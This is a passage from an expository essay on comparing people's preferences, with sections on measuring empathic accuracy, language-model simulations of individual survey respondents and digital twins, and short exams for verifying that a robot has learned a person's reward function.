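Carol's choice is also only as good as her ability to imagine being Alice and Bob. In his essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that imagination is limited by the imaginer's own experience. He could picture himself hanging upside down and finding his way by listening for echoes, but this told him only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does. He thought there is a fact about what it is like for the bat, but that a being with different senses may be unable to grasp it.

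He also thought that people are often similar enough to take up one another's point of view, so Carol should find it much easier to imagine being Bob than being a bat. But Harsanyi concedes that imagination can fail even between people. He describes a group who claim to get great pleasure from an obscure kind of abstract art. An observer who tries hard but feels nothing when looking at it may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

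L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes a similar gap within a single life. One of her examples is the durian, a fruit whose taste people can't know until they try it. If the last cookie is durian-flavoured and neither Alice nor Bob has tasted durian, neither they nor the assistant can imagine how much each would like it. Bob's answer to the question would be a guess, because he lacks evidence that a bite of the cookie would supply.

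Paul's more serious examples, such as having a child, can also change what a person cares about. Someone who values quiet and independence may become a parent who would give up both without regret. More evidence won't settle whether to count the opinion they held beforehand, when they didn't know what parenthood is like, or the one they hold now that it has changed them.

One reply, made by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman in 2015, is that a woman can decide rationally whether to have a child by relying on what others say about its value, even if she can't imagine it herself. Similarly, if nine in ten people who share Bob's other tastes enjoy durian, the assistant has good reason to expect that he will. Paul objects that a person can't know from such figures which group they will fall into, and that someone who chose their life this way would be leaving out their own point of view. Her objection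 matters much less when choosing a cookie than when deciding whether to have a child.

But testimony doesn't remove the problem of units, because each person who calls durian "wonderful" is using their own scale. Their reports can show that Alice and Bob would probably both like the cookie, but not which of them would like it more.

### An exchange rate between two people

Narens and Luce (1983) suggested a different explanation of everyday comparisons, in which people who live together settle on a convention and then mistake it for a fact. Narens and Skyrms (2018), in *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, work out how this could happen. Their example is Adam and Eve deciding who washes the dishes, but the same mathematics applies to Alice and Bob.

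Each of them has extended preferences, and so an opinion about how much the other's gains count. Alice's trade-off constant is

a = (Bob's best − Bob's worst) / (Alice's best − Alice's worst)

where all four values come from Alice's own extended utility function. Bob's constant, b, is the same ratio calculated from his. Multiplying all of Alice's numbers by ten, or adding seven to them, leaves a unchanged, so the two constants can be compared directly.

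If only the cookie is at stake, "best" means having it and "worst" means going without. Suppose a is 0.5, so Alice thinks Bob would gain half as much as she would, and b is 1.7, so Bob thinks he would gain 1.7 times as much as she would. Each then claims the cookie. If their opinions were swapped, each would insist that the other take it. In each round of discussion, Alice moves her figure an eighth of the way towards Bob's current one, and Bob moves his a quarter of the way towards hers.

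| | Alice's constant | Bob's constant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 1.70 | 1.20 |
| After one round | 0.65 | 1.40 | 0.75 |
| After two rounds | 0.74 | 1.21 | 0.47 |
| Eventually | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

They end up agreeing that Bob would gain slightly less, so Alice gets the cookie. If Alice had moved a quarter of the way and Bob an eighth, they would have met at 1.3 and Bob would have gotten it.

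Narens and Skyrms prove that the gap always closes if each round shrinks any gap that remains, and the new size depends continuously on the old one. A gap that keeps shrinking must approach some limit. By continuity, a gap of exactly that size would not change in the next round, so the limit must be zero. The result holds whether people compromise quickly, slowly or at a changing pace, and it extends to larger groups. But it assumes good will. If Bob exaggerates to exploit Alice's willingness to compromise, they may settle on a figure that suits him or never agree.

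The theorem doesn't prove that comparisons are only conventions. Two people guessing the length of a table would also converge if they kept moving towards each other's guesses, even though the table has an actual length. The convention view is plausible because nothing in the comparison corresponds to the table's length. Alice and Bob could have settled on 0.9 or 1.3, and their preferences about cookies and apples fit both figures equally well.

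Narens and Luce proposed a test that uses three people. Suppose Bob and Alice have agreed that his units count for twice hers, and Alice and Carol have agreed that Alice's count for twice Carol's. If both agreements are objectively correct, Bob's units must count for four times Carol's. But Bob and Carol, talking separately, may have agreed on three times. Narens and Luce thought such mismatches were likely among people who never all meet. A mismatch would show that at least one pair was wrong to think it had found an objective rate, but such a rate could still exist, since people also make inconsistent estimates of real quantities. Narens and Skyrms say the difficulty is finding suitable data, though they think their model suggests experiments that could produce it.

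### What the assistant could check

If such comparisons are conventions, the assistant can still check several things. It can ask Alice and Bob separately for their trade-off constants and see whether they match. It can predict who will get the next cookie and whether the arrangement will last, and it can look at how they reached the arrangement. If Bob conceded only because Alice had exaggerated how much she loves cookies, he might withdraw his agreement once he found out. That would be a reason to call the arrangement unfair, but not inaccurate, because there would be no true exchange rate to compare it with.

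If Harsanyi is right, the same arrangement could be a mistake, because Alice could have spent years eating cookies that would have given Bob more pleasure. The assistant would see the same choices and hear the same conversations either way. Whether it has missed a fact depends on a philosophical question that it can't answer from its records, as it does when two interpretations fit a stranger equally well.

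Narens and Skyrms think it is more productive to treat comparisons as social contracts and accept that many different contracts would work. That suits flatmates, who can object and adjust. It gives much less guidance for a system that divides something between strangers, such as places on a course, because the strangers have never settled on an exchange rate and the designers will have to choose one for them. The designers could follow Robbins and assume that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, provided they present this as their own assumption and not as something the system found in people's behaviour.

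## Guesses about a person, scored against that person's answers

There is no agreed answer for scoring the guess that Bob wants the cookie more than Alice does. A guess about Bob's thoughts alone is easier to score, because he can write them down before he hears the guess. Since about 1990, psychologists have scored guesses against people's own reports to measure how well people guess one another's thoughts. AI researchers now use such reports to measure how well a language model can answer questions as a particular person would.

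### Reading thoughts from a recording

The psychologist William Ickes developed the best-known method. Two people talk while a camera records them. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a distinct thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. They then watch it again and guess what their partner was thinking or feeling at each point the partner marked. Judges score how closely the guesses match the partner's reports, and Ickes calls this score empathic accuracy.

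In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues (2016) used a version of this method with 155 couples, who had been together for 12 years on average. Each couple discussed a disagreement for 11 minutes, and the recording stopped every 90 seconds, which allows about seven guesses about the partner's thoughts. Judges compared each guess with the partner's report and gave it 2 points if the content was essentially the same, 1 if it was similar and 0 if it was different. Partners averaged about 20% of the maximum score for thoughts and 21% for feelings. With 14 possible points, 20% is about three points, such as one guess that scored 2 and another that scored 1.

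Ickes gave round figures for this line of research in an interview with Bye (2011). People who rely only on the theme of the conversation and on general knowledge, such as stereotypes, score about 5%. Strangers who have just talked to each other average about 20% and close friends about 30%. Married couples do about as well as close friends or slightly better. Scores seem to reach at most about 60%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* gives a typical range of 25% to 35%, and adds that accuracy tends to decline in long marriages.

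The arguing couples therefore did no better than Ickes's strangers. They may not have wanted to know what their partners were thinking, since earlier studies found that people read a partner less accurately when the truth would threaten the relationship. The fixed stops could also have lowered the scores. A man thinking about nothing in particular at the 90-second mark still had to write something, and his wife could lose points even though he had no definite thought for her to guess.

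A psychologist can check a judgement of someone's personality against what their friends say. But Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* that only the person who had a passing thought can report it. They also describe an alternative method, in which people move a slider to show how good or bad they felt during a recording, and guessers use the slider to estimate those feelings. In one study that used both methods, guessers' scores on one were unrelated to their scores on the other, so someone who tracks a friend's mood well may still have little idea what the friend is thinking about.

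With ratings, a guesser can also be right about the changes and wrong about the level. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* separates the two. If a man reports his irritation as 3, 5 and 4 at three points in a conversation, and his wife guesses 5, 7 and 6, she has tracked the changes exactly but guessed 2 points too high each time. That error is easy to correct if someone can compare her guesses with his reports.

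### Words and stereotypes

Experiments suggest that people who are good at guessing what others are thinking rely mostly on what they hear, not on faces and posture as is often imagined. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) describes a study in which people who only heard a conversation guessed about as well as people who also saw it. Both groups did better than people who saw the video with the words obscured. In another study, even a typed transcript was more useful than silent video. A recent review, *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* (Schroeder, Husman and Hodges, 2025), lists the person's words among the three best-supported sources of accuracy, along with knowing the person and having correct general beliefs about people like them.

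Hodges and Kezer's experiment shows how much general beliefs can contribute to a score. They asked 326 White American students to guess the thoughts of nine men who had grown up in the Middle East. Students whose guesses were more stereotypical scored higher, although the researchers had expected stereotypes to mislead them. The students' stereotypes may have been less negative than Hodges and Kezer had assumed, and so closer to what the men were thinking.

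In 1955, the psychologist Lee Cronbach objected that people could do well on an earlier test of empathy by knowing the "generalized other", meaning how people in some group usually describe themselves. Someone who believes that Harvard graduates are self-confident may correctly guess how a particular graduate rates himself without having learned anything else about him. To show insight into an individual, a guesser has to score higher than someone with only this general knowledge would.

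If words carry most of the information, a language model that reads transcripts should have a good chance at this task. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that large language models outscored people, including psychology students, on standardised tests of recognising thoughts and feelings. But these tests have fixed answer keys, so a model could score well by learning what most people would feel in a situation and still be unable to tell what a particular man was thinking at a given moment in an argument with his wife.

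### Imagining someone's position, or asking them

The usual advice for understanding someone is to put yourself in their position. Eyal, Steffel and Epley tested this advice in 25 experiments, reported in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). They first described some of the tests to 336 people, and 68% predicted that imagining the other person's perspective would make guesses more accurate.

In each experiment, the researchers told one group to imagine being the other person and gave a control group no such instruction. The first 15 experiments used standard tests, such as naming the emotion in a photograph or spotting a lie. The others mostly asked people to predict the preferences and opinions of a stranger or a partner, and the researchers compared these predictions with that person's own answers.

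Across all 25 experiments, telling people to imagine the other person's perspective made them slightly less accurate. Their average score was 0.23 standard deviations below that of the control group, which had no instructions (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32), so the average person told to imagine did worse than about 59% of the control group. The effect was statistically significant in only a few of the individual experiments, so the evidence that the instruction does harm is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help. People in the control groups were also free to imagine the other person's perspective, so the experiments don't show that people can guess accurately without doing so, only that telling them to do it doesn't improve their guesses.

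The last experiment added a third strategy, asking the other person directly. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 opinion statements. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements. The table gives the correlation between predictions and answers, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation.

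| What the predictor did first | Correlation with the partner's answers | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 0.65–0.66 | 6.4–7.4 | 13.5–14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking their partner made people much more accurate, but only on the statements the couple had discussed. On the rest, people who had asked about half the statements were no more accurate than the control group. Eyal and colleagues had chosen unrelated statements, so an answer about one gave little information about the others. People in every group also greatly overestimated how many they had got right, so their confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy.

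Asking helps partly because of how the test is designed. A man who says aloud that he strongly agrees with a statement will probably write down much the same a few minutes later, whether or not he had an opinion before his wife asked. Couples who discussed every statement also gave more similar answers than couples in the control group, so the conversations may have changed some opinions. These results are discouraging for anyone who, like Harsanyi, relies on imagining being another person, although the experiments didn't ask people to compare how strongly two people feel.

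### A thousand people and their simulations

Joon Sung Park, a computer scientist at Stanford, had earlier built a simulated town with 25 characters run by a language model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the characters held conversations, formed relationships and organised activities together. They could seem believable, but they were invented, so what they said could not be checked against a real person's answers.

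He and his colleagues then simulated real people. Their study first appeared in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. The revised version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), repeats the simulations with a newer model. The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults to match the population on age, sex, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours, about topics from their life story to their views on current issues. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games.

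The researchers gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, information about each person and instructed it to answer as that person would. In some versions the model received only demographic information, such as age, race and politics. In others it received the interview transcript, the person's answers to other survey questions, or both. The researchers removed survey questions that substantially overlapped with the interview, then compared the model's answers with the person's own. Park said in Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* that the participants' answers "basically become our ground truth".

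With both the interview and the survey, the simulation chose the same answer as the person on 72.8% of the General Social Survey questions. People agreed with their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time. Such inconsistency is familiar from the raters who scored one AI answer differently on different occasions, and it seems unfair to blame the simulation for all of it. Researchers therefore often report normalised accuracy, which is the simulation's agreement with the person divided by the person's agreement with themselves:

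72.8 ÷ 79.5 = 0.92

The 2024 version reported a normalised accuracy of 85%. For comparison, predicting the most common answer to each question for everybody, with no information about the individual, already gives 59.3%, or 75% after normalising. The last column below shows how much of the gap between that method and the person's own retest each simulation closed.

| Source of the prediction | Agreement with the person | Normalised accuracy | Share of the distance covered |
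|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

On this measure, demographics added almost nothing useful to the simulation, but the interview added a good deal. Park and colleagues also compared each simulation with a generic one that had no information about anybody. The demographic simulation agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. The simulation based on the interview and survey agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time. The fuller simulation was therefore closer to the individual than to the model's version of an average person, which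 answers Cronbach's objection fairly well for this survey.

Some of the language model's success was simple retrieval. Even after the researchers had removed overlapping questions, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. A standard statistical method reached 72.6% using only demographics and survey answers, but unlike the language model, it had to be trained on other participants' answers to the same questions.

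The simulations did much worse on the economic games. In one of them, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fullest simulation, which used a two-hour interview and a long survey, missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. The demographic simulation missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so there was something stable to predict, but the interview and survey didn't help the model predict it. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture the values people express, but may not capture how those values become behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

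### How well perfect knowledge would score

Dividing by the person's own consistency treats the second answer as the best that any prediction could do. In fact, a system could do better. Suppose each report, X, is the sum of a stable attitude, T, and a random error, E, which might come from a passing mood or a slip of the mouse:

X₁ = T + E₁

X₂ = T + E₂

Suppose the variance of T across people, a measure of how much they differ, is 64, and the variance of each error is 36. A report then has a variance of 100. If the errors are unrelated to the attitude and to each other, the two reports have only T in common, so the correlation between them is 64/100 = 0.64. Psychologists call this figure the reliability of the report. The correlation between T and a single report is

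64 / (√64 × √100) = 64/80 = 0.8

which is the square root of the reliability. A system that knew everyone's stable attitude perfectly would therefore still correlate only 0.8 with what they said on one occasion. But it would beat their own second report, which correlates 0.64, and its normalised score would be 0.8/0.64, or 125%.

The same thing happens with exact matches. If a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, her answers on two occasions will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a system that always predicts her usual answer will be right 80% of the time. A normalised accuracy of 100% therefore doesn't prove that a system has learned everything stable about a person.

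Charles Spearman's correction for unreliability deals with this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, the person's and the prediction's. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between people's first and second answers, so predictions made with perfect knowledge of a person would correlate about 0.87 with one set of answers. Their fullest simulation correlated 0.64, which rises to 0.74 after the correction. If people's inconsistency were the only thing lowering the simulation's correlation, the corrected figure would be about 1.

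The correction's accuracy depends on its assumption about errors. Answers look more reliable than the attitudes behind them when people remember what they said two weeks ago and repeat it to seem consistent, and less reliable when people change their minds for good reasons.

### Digital twins and new questions

Companies now sell simulations of individuals, called digital twins, to stand in for customers or voters who would be slow or expensive to ask. Much of the public research uses a dataset called Twin-2K-500. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the dataset covers 2,058 Americans who answered questions about their personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and reactions to prices. It also reports that the first twins built from the dataset had an accuracy of 0.72, or 0.88 after normalising.

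Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested the twins on entirely new topics and compared them with simpler simulations, neither of which had been done with these twins before. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people from the dataset, measuring 164 outcomes, such as how people felt about hiring algorithms and whether they would share a particular article. Each twin was a language model with one participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions in its prompt.

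Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
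| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers score 0.629. The model with no personal information achieved 88% of the twins' improvement over random answers. The difference between the full twins and the demographic ones was not statistically significant.

Accuracy of this kind can be high even when the predictions are the same for everyone. Suppose half of a group answers 4 on the seven-point scale and the other half answers 5. Predicting 4 for everyone gives an average error of half a point and an accuracy of 0.92. The correlation across people is a better test of whether predictions distinguish between them. The full twins had the highest correlation, but 0.20 is weak and accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people's answers. Unreliable answers can't explain such a low figure, because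 if the reliability were 0.64, perfect knowledge would give a correlation of 0.8.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about predicting personality from people's writing. Many of the models it tests had a low average error because their predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

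Park's simulations did much better than Peng's, and the newer model may be part of the reason. The fit between the questions and the information about the person probably matters too. A two-hour conversation about someone's life and opinions is relevant to a survey about politics, religion and family, whereas 500 answers about personality and prices may reveal little about a reaction to an unfamiliar hiring algorithm. Eyal's couples showed the same pattern on a small scale, as their predictions improved only for the statements they had discussed. If this is right, an assistant that knows a man's views on work and family may predict his views on retirement well, but be little better than a stranger at predicting what he would think of a technology that doesn't exist yet.

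### What a correct prediction confirms

A system that predicts a person's unseen answers more accurately than a guess based on people in general has learned something about how that person responds. This is useful for a company that wants to know what its customers would say in a survey.

Correctly predicting a person's answer doesn't show that the answer accurately describes the person's mind. Suppose 100 people say they would rather spend their evenings reading than watching videos. Sixty of them really would, and the other 40 are repeating something that sounds respectable. A simulation that predicts all 100 answers gets a perfect score whether or not it can distinguish the two groups.

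Retesting doesn't solve this, because people who are consistently wrong about themselves will repeat the same wrong answers. In the equations above, T is the average answer someone would give if we could ask them many times without their remembering. If a woman always overstates how much she wants to read, her overstatement is part of T. A man who has no opinion and picks answers at random still has a T. Even a corrected correlation of 1 would therefore show only that the system could predict what people tend to say. People also sometimes defend choices they never made, and a perfect simulation of them would have to do the same.

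Eyal and colleagues accept that people are often wrong about why they do things, but point out that reports of conscious beliefs, emotions and attitudes are still among the best predictors of behaviour. This suggests that prediction is easier to defend as a check when a system predicts several different things at once. Say a system concludes that the man who watches videos every night wants to read and lapses when he is tired. It predicts that he will say so when asked in several ways, that he will read on most evenings once automatic playback is off, and that he will regret the videos the next morning. If all three come true, it would be hard to argue that he was only saying what sounds respectable.

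The strength of this evidence depends on how independent the predictions are. Suppose each has an 80% chance of coming true if he wants to read, and a 30% chance if he doesn't. If the predictions are independent, three successes favour the first explanation by about 19 to 1 (0.8³ ÷ 0.3³). But he also reports his regret himself. If he says he regrets the videos for the same reason that he says he wants to read, those two successes count as little more than one, and the ratio falls to about 7 to 1.

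Even 19 to 1 depends on a normative assumption, that people who want something will usually pursue it when it is easy and be sorry when they miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that some explanation with the opposite values would predict the same answers, evenings and regrets. Few people would take that explanation seriously, so it seems reasonable to accept the assumption in order to get a much better check than his answers alone.

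The simulations don't yet support this defence. Park and colleagues used the same interviews to predict people's answers and their choices in games, and the interviews improved predictions of the answers but not of the choices. Those games are a narrow sample of behaviour, and generosity towards a stranger may be harder to infer from an interview than a wish to read more. A fairer test would have the system use one interview with the man to predict his answers, how he spends his evenings without automatic playback, and which evenings he regrets a month later. If it succeeded only with his answers, it would have learned how he describes himself, and an assistant that acted on its conclusions might fill his evenings with books he doesn't want to read.

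## A test of whether a machine has learned its user's values

Someone who buys a robot may not need to know how it learned what she wants, as long as she can check that it did. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) designed a short exam for this, which they compare to a driving test. The same exam is meant to work for any robot that has stopped learning, and to tell aligned robots from misaligned ones with as few questions as possible.

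They define alignment as low regret under the person's reward function. Let V*(s) be the reward that the best policy would collect from situation s, and V(s) the reward that the robot collects. The robot is ε-aligned if

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

in every situation s. Exact alignment means that ε is 0. The robot's reward function doesn't have to match the person's, which is sensible because, as with the drivers' routes, many reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

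### Two questions for a garden robot

Brown and colleagues start with an ideal case in which the person can write down her reward function and the robot always takes the best action according to its own. Both functions are weighted sums of the same known features, but the weights may differ.

Suppose a woman has a robot that carries tools from her gate to her shed, and the only features are path tiles and flower-bed tiles. She scores each path tile −1, because she wants her tools soon, and each bed tile −4. The robot can go around the flower bed, which takes four path tiles, or cut across it, which takes one path tile and one bed tile. Going around scores −4 and cutting across scores −5, so she wants it to go around.

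Let p and b be the robot's own weights for a path tile and a bed tile. It is certain to go around only if 4p > p + b, or b < 3p. It also has to set off promptly. If waiting one turn counts the same as crossing another path tile, it won't delay as long as p < 0. The test needs to check only these two conditions. Elsewhere in the garden, two path tiles might replace one bed tile, which would add the condition b < 2p, but any robot that meets the first two conditions also meets this one. The examiner can find and remove such redundant conditions with linear programming.

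| Robot | p | b | Going around | Cutting across | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −7 | −8 | −9 | Passes |
| B | −1 | −2 | −4 | −3 | Fails, because it cuts across |
| C | −1 | −3 | −4 | −4 | Fails, because it may do either |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fails, because it may do anything |
| E | 1 | −4 | 4 | −3 | Fails, because it never leaves the path |

Robots C and D show why the inequalities have to be strict. Going around is tied with cutting across as the best option for both, so an observer who saw them go around would find nothing wrong, but next time they might cut across. Ng and Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning describes the larger set of rewards consistent with a person's behaviour, which includes those of C and D. Brown and colleagues remove such borderline cases and call what remains the aligned reward polytope, a region with flat sides. Every robot whose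 reward lies inside it is aligned, but a few aligned robots may fall outside, such as one that strongly dislikes one of two routes the woman likes equally and always takes the other.

The number of questions needed depends on what kind the robot can answer. If it can report its weights, one question is enough. If it can report only its reward for particular situations, the examiner needs at most one question per feature. If it can only compare routes, the garden exam takes two questions: whether it would rather go around or across, and whether it would rather leave now or wait. Two comparisons are also enough to verify any rational robot in an example from the paper, where the robot has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water.

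### Why checking can be quicker than learning

Finding a whole number between 1 and 1,000 by repeatedly halving the range takes about ten yes-or-no questions. Someone who already thinks the number is 614 can confirm it with two, by asking whether it is above 613 and whether it is below 615. Brown and colleagues prove a similar result for reward functions.

The test puts the person's rewards on a scale from 0 for the worst situation to 1 for the best. The examiner then builds two artificial environments. In each, the robot can stay where it is forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to either the best situation or the worst. If the person scores a situation at 0.6, the gamble there might offer a 55% chance of the best outcome in the first environment and a 65% chance in the second. An aligned robot should stay put in the first and gamble in the second. If it does, its own score for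 that situation must be between 0.55 and 0.65. The examiner sets the odds separately for each situation, so the same two environments check them all at once. Ramsey used gambles in much the same way to measure a person's desires.

The margin on each side is ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 1, this is 0.05. Errors of up to 0.05 per step add up to at most 0.5 after discounting. The robot could overrate its chosen plan by up to 0.5 and underrate the best plan by up to 0.5, so its regret is at most 1, out of a possible total of 10.

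The exam therefore needs two queries, however many situations there are. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) use a form of the halving strategy to learn the reward function to a precision of ε, with a number of queries that grows with log |S| + log(1/ε), where |S| is the number of situations. In both cases each query requires a whole policy as its answer, so with 1,000 situations each of the examiner's two queries requires about 1,000 decisions.

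The guarantee requires the examiner to know the person's reward for every situation and be able to build any environment, and the robot to be perfectly rational. Brown and colleagues say that the result covers every environment with the same situations and rewards, including those with other discount factors. But a margin set for a discount factor of 0.9 allows ten times as much regret at 0.99, so the guarantee seems to hold only up to the discount factor the examiner assumed. A robot that values every situation equally could also pass by breaking each tie in the right direction, so the proof has to assume that the robot prefers some situations to others.

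Real examiners usually have to choose from a limited set of environments. Amin and Singh point out that trying all of them then gives an observer all the information available, which may not be enough. If the woman's garden has no pond, no exam held there can show what value the robot places on water. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves the reward ambiguous if another environment offers trade-offs that the first lacks. They study teaching, but an examiner could use the same idea to pick test sites. In their simulations, lessons in carefully chosen layouts taught robots a reward function that worked almost perfectly in new layouts, while the same number of lessons spread at random did worse.

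### Robots that can only show what they do

Many robots can't report their weights or compare routes, so the examiner can only put them in a situation and watch. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such observations can establish exact alignment without further assumptions. A robot with an independent 99% chance of going around the flower bed on each trial has a 37% chance of doing so 100 times in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰).

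The researchers tested three shortcuts for choosing which situations to observe, using simulated robots with randomly generated reward functions. Exams in which the robot reported weights or comparisons produced no false positives, meaning that no misaligned robot passed. The most accurate shortcut, which was to observe the robot along a few informative routes, produced only occasional false positives. The second was to observe one decision for each non-redundant condition in the polytope. It needed fewer observations but let more misaligned robots pass. The third was to test situations where a bad choice would have serious consequences, and it included many redundant questions. Its false positive rate depended heavily on how serious the consequences had to be for the examiner to include a situation.

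### Where the answer key comes from

So far the woman has been able to write down −1 and −4. Most people can't do this for anything important, so Brown and colleagues propose inferring the reward function for them. An AI system shows the person pairs of outcomes, asks which she prefers, and estimates her weights from the answers. It then discards duplicate questions, questions whose two options it estimates differ by less than ε, and questions that the others make redundant. The remaining questions become the exam, with her answers as the key.

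The researchers tried this in a driving simulator, first with a simulated person whose reward function they had chosen. The best exams classified every robot correctly, and one of these had only six questions, selected from 100 that the simulated person had answered. The researchers counted a robot as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on a much larger set of questions, drawn from more than 1,000. The result shows that a six-question exam can replace a very long one, but it is less direct evidence that robots that pass will drive well.

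In a small pilot study, the researchers used their own preferences. They generated reward functions close to the one they had inferred and labelled a robot aligned if its driving looked reasonable to them. They describe this labelling as "unjustified" because it ignores how the robot would behave in situations that sensible driving rarely leads to. At the best of several values of ε, the exam matched their labels 72% of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because they had aimed for a roughly even mix of aligned and misaligned robots.

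The answer key has the same weaknesses as any other inferred preference. For the man who watches videos every night, the viewing log and his ratings of messages led to reward functions with opposite signs. An assistant that starts the next episode would pass an exam based on the log but fail one based on his ratings, and an assistant that reminds him about his novel would get the opposite results.

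*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, 2022) describes a robot that judges whether it has seen enough demonstrations. The robot calculates an upper limit on its regret that should hold with high confidence, and stops asking for demonstrations once that limit is low enough. It calculates the limit from the reward functions it has inferred, so if it wrongly assumes that the man's habits reflect his wishes, another month of videos will make it more confident without making it more accurate.

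### What a pass still shows

An exam with an inferred answer key can still catch a robot that failed to learn what its data implied, or one whose behaviour changed after a software update. It also lets a buyer compare robots from several companies by one standard. The exam is more informative if the robot never saw the answers used to infer the key. If the robot learned from those answers, it and the key could contain the same mistake, and a pass would show only that they agree.

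A failure is also useful, because it identifies a question on which the robot and the key disagree. The woman can then decide which of them is wrong. She may also discover that her own answers conflict. If she says that the robot should go around the bed, and also that it should cut across in the same circumstances, no weights satisfy the key, so every robot will fail.

Perhaps the greatest advantage of a short exam is that a person can read it. The woman may be able to check six answers even if she can't write a reward function. She should answer the questions again before she sees the key, since people often accept and defend answers they never gave. She can also adopt these six answers as the standard for her robot, whatever she preferred before.

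### An exam with many requirements

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) drops the assumptions that the system is rational and that its values are a weighted sum of known features, and replaces the single reward function with a large pool of requirements. Each requirement has its own examples, a way to score errors from 0 to 1, and a limit on the average error. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive like a person on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in rare emergencies. Good performance on ordinary roads can't make up for failing the emergency requirement.

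The examiner draws requirements at random from the pool, tests the finished system on new examples of each, and accepts it only if it passes every one. Suppose the examiner wants to reject any system whose error exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on more than 5% of the requirements. By the paper's formula, testing 120 requirements with 35 examples each (4,200 in all) gives such a system at most a 5% chance of passing. If nearly all the systems that companies submit are bad, most of those that pass may still be bad, so passing doesn't mean a system has a 95% chance of being good. Good systems can also fail by chance, especially if their error is close to a limit. If developers use the results to improve the system, they need a new sample to test it again.

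The guarantee applies only to the pool. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say it is still an open problem how to choose requirements that represent what people intend. They suggest having an AI system write them, but warn that it might have the same blind spots as the system it is testing. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on checking the work of AI systems that write code, adds that people often can't state everything they expect until they see an example that violates it. The woman might not think to mention birds' nests until the robot has driven over one.

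### Situations the exam left out

Even with a perfect answer key, the examiner wants to know how the robot will behave in untested places. In Brown and colleagues' exam, the robot knows what its actions will lead to. But a real robot might share the woman's dislike of trampled flowers and still slide into the flower bed because it has never encountered ice. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate what an observer can infer about a machine's behaviour in new situations when its beliefs about them are unknown.

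The test treats the machine as if it had a model of cause and effect and chose whatever that model predicts will turn out best. It assumes that the machine's beliefs about its own decisions are correct in the tested environment, a condition called grounding, and that the observer can see the outcome the machine is trying to maximise. The observer can then ask whether every model that fits the record would lead the machine to reject a particular option.

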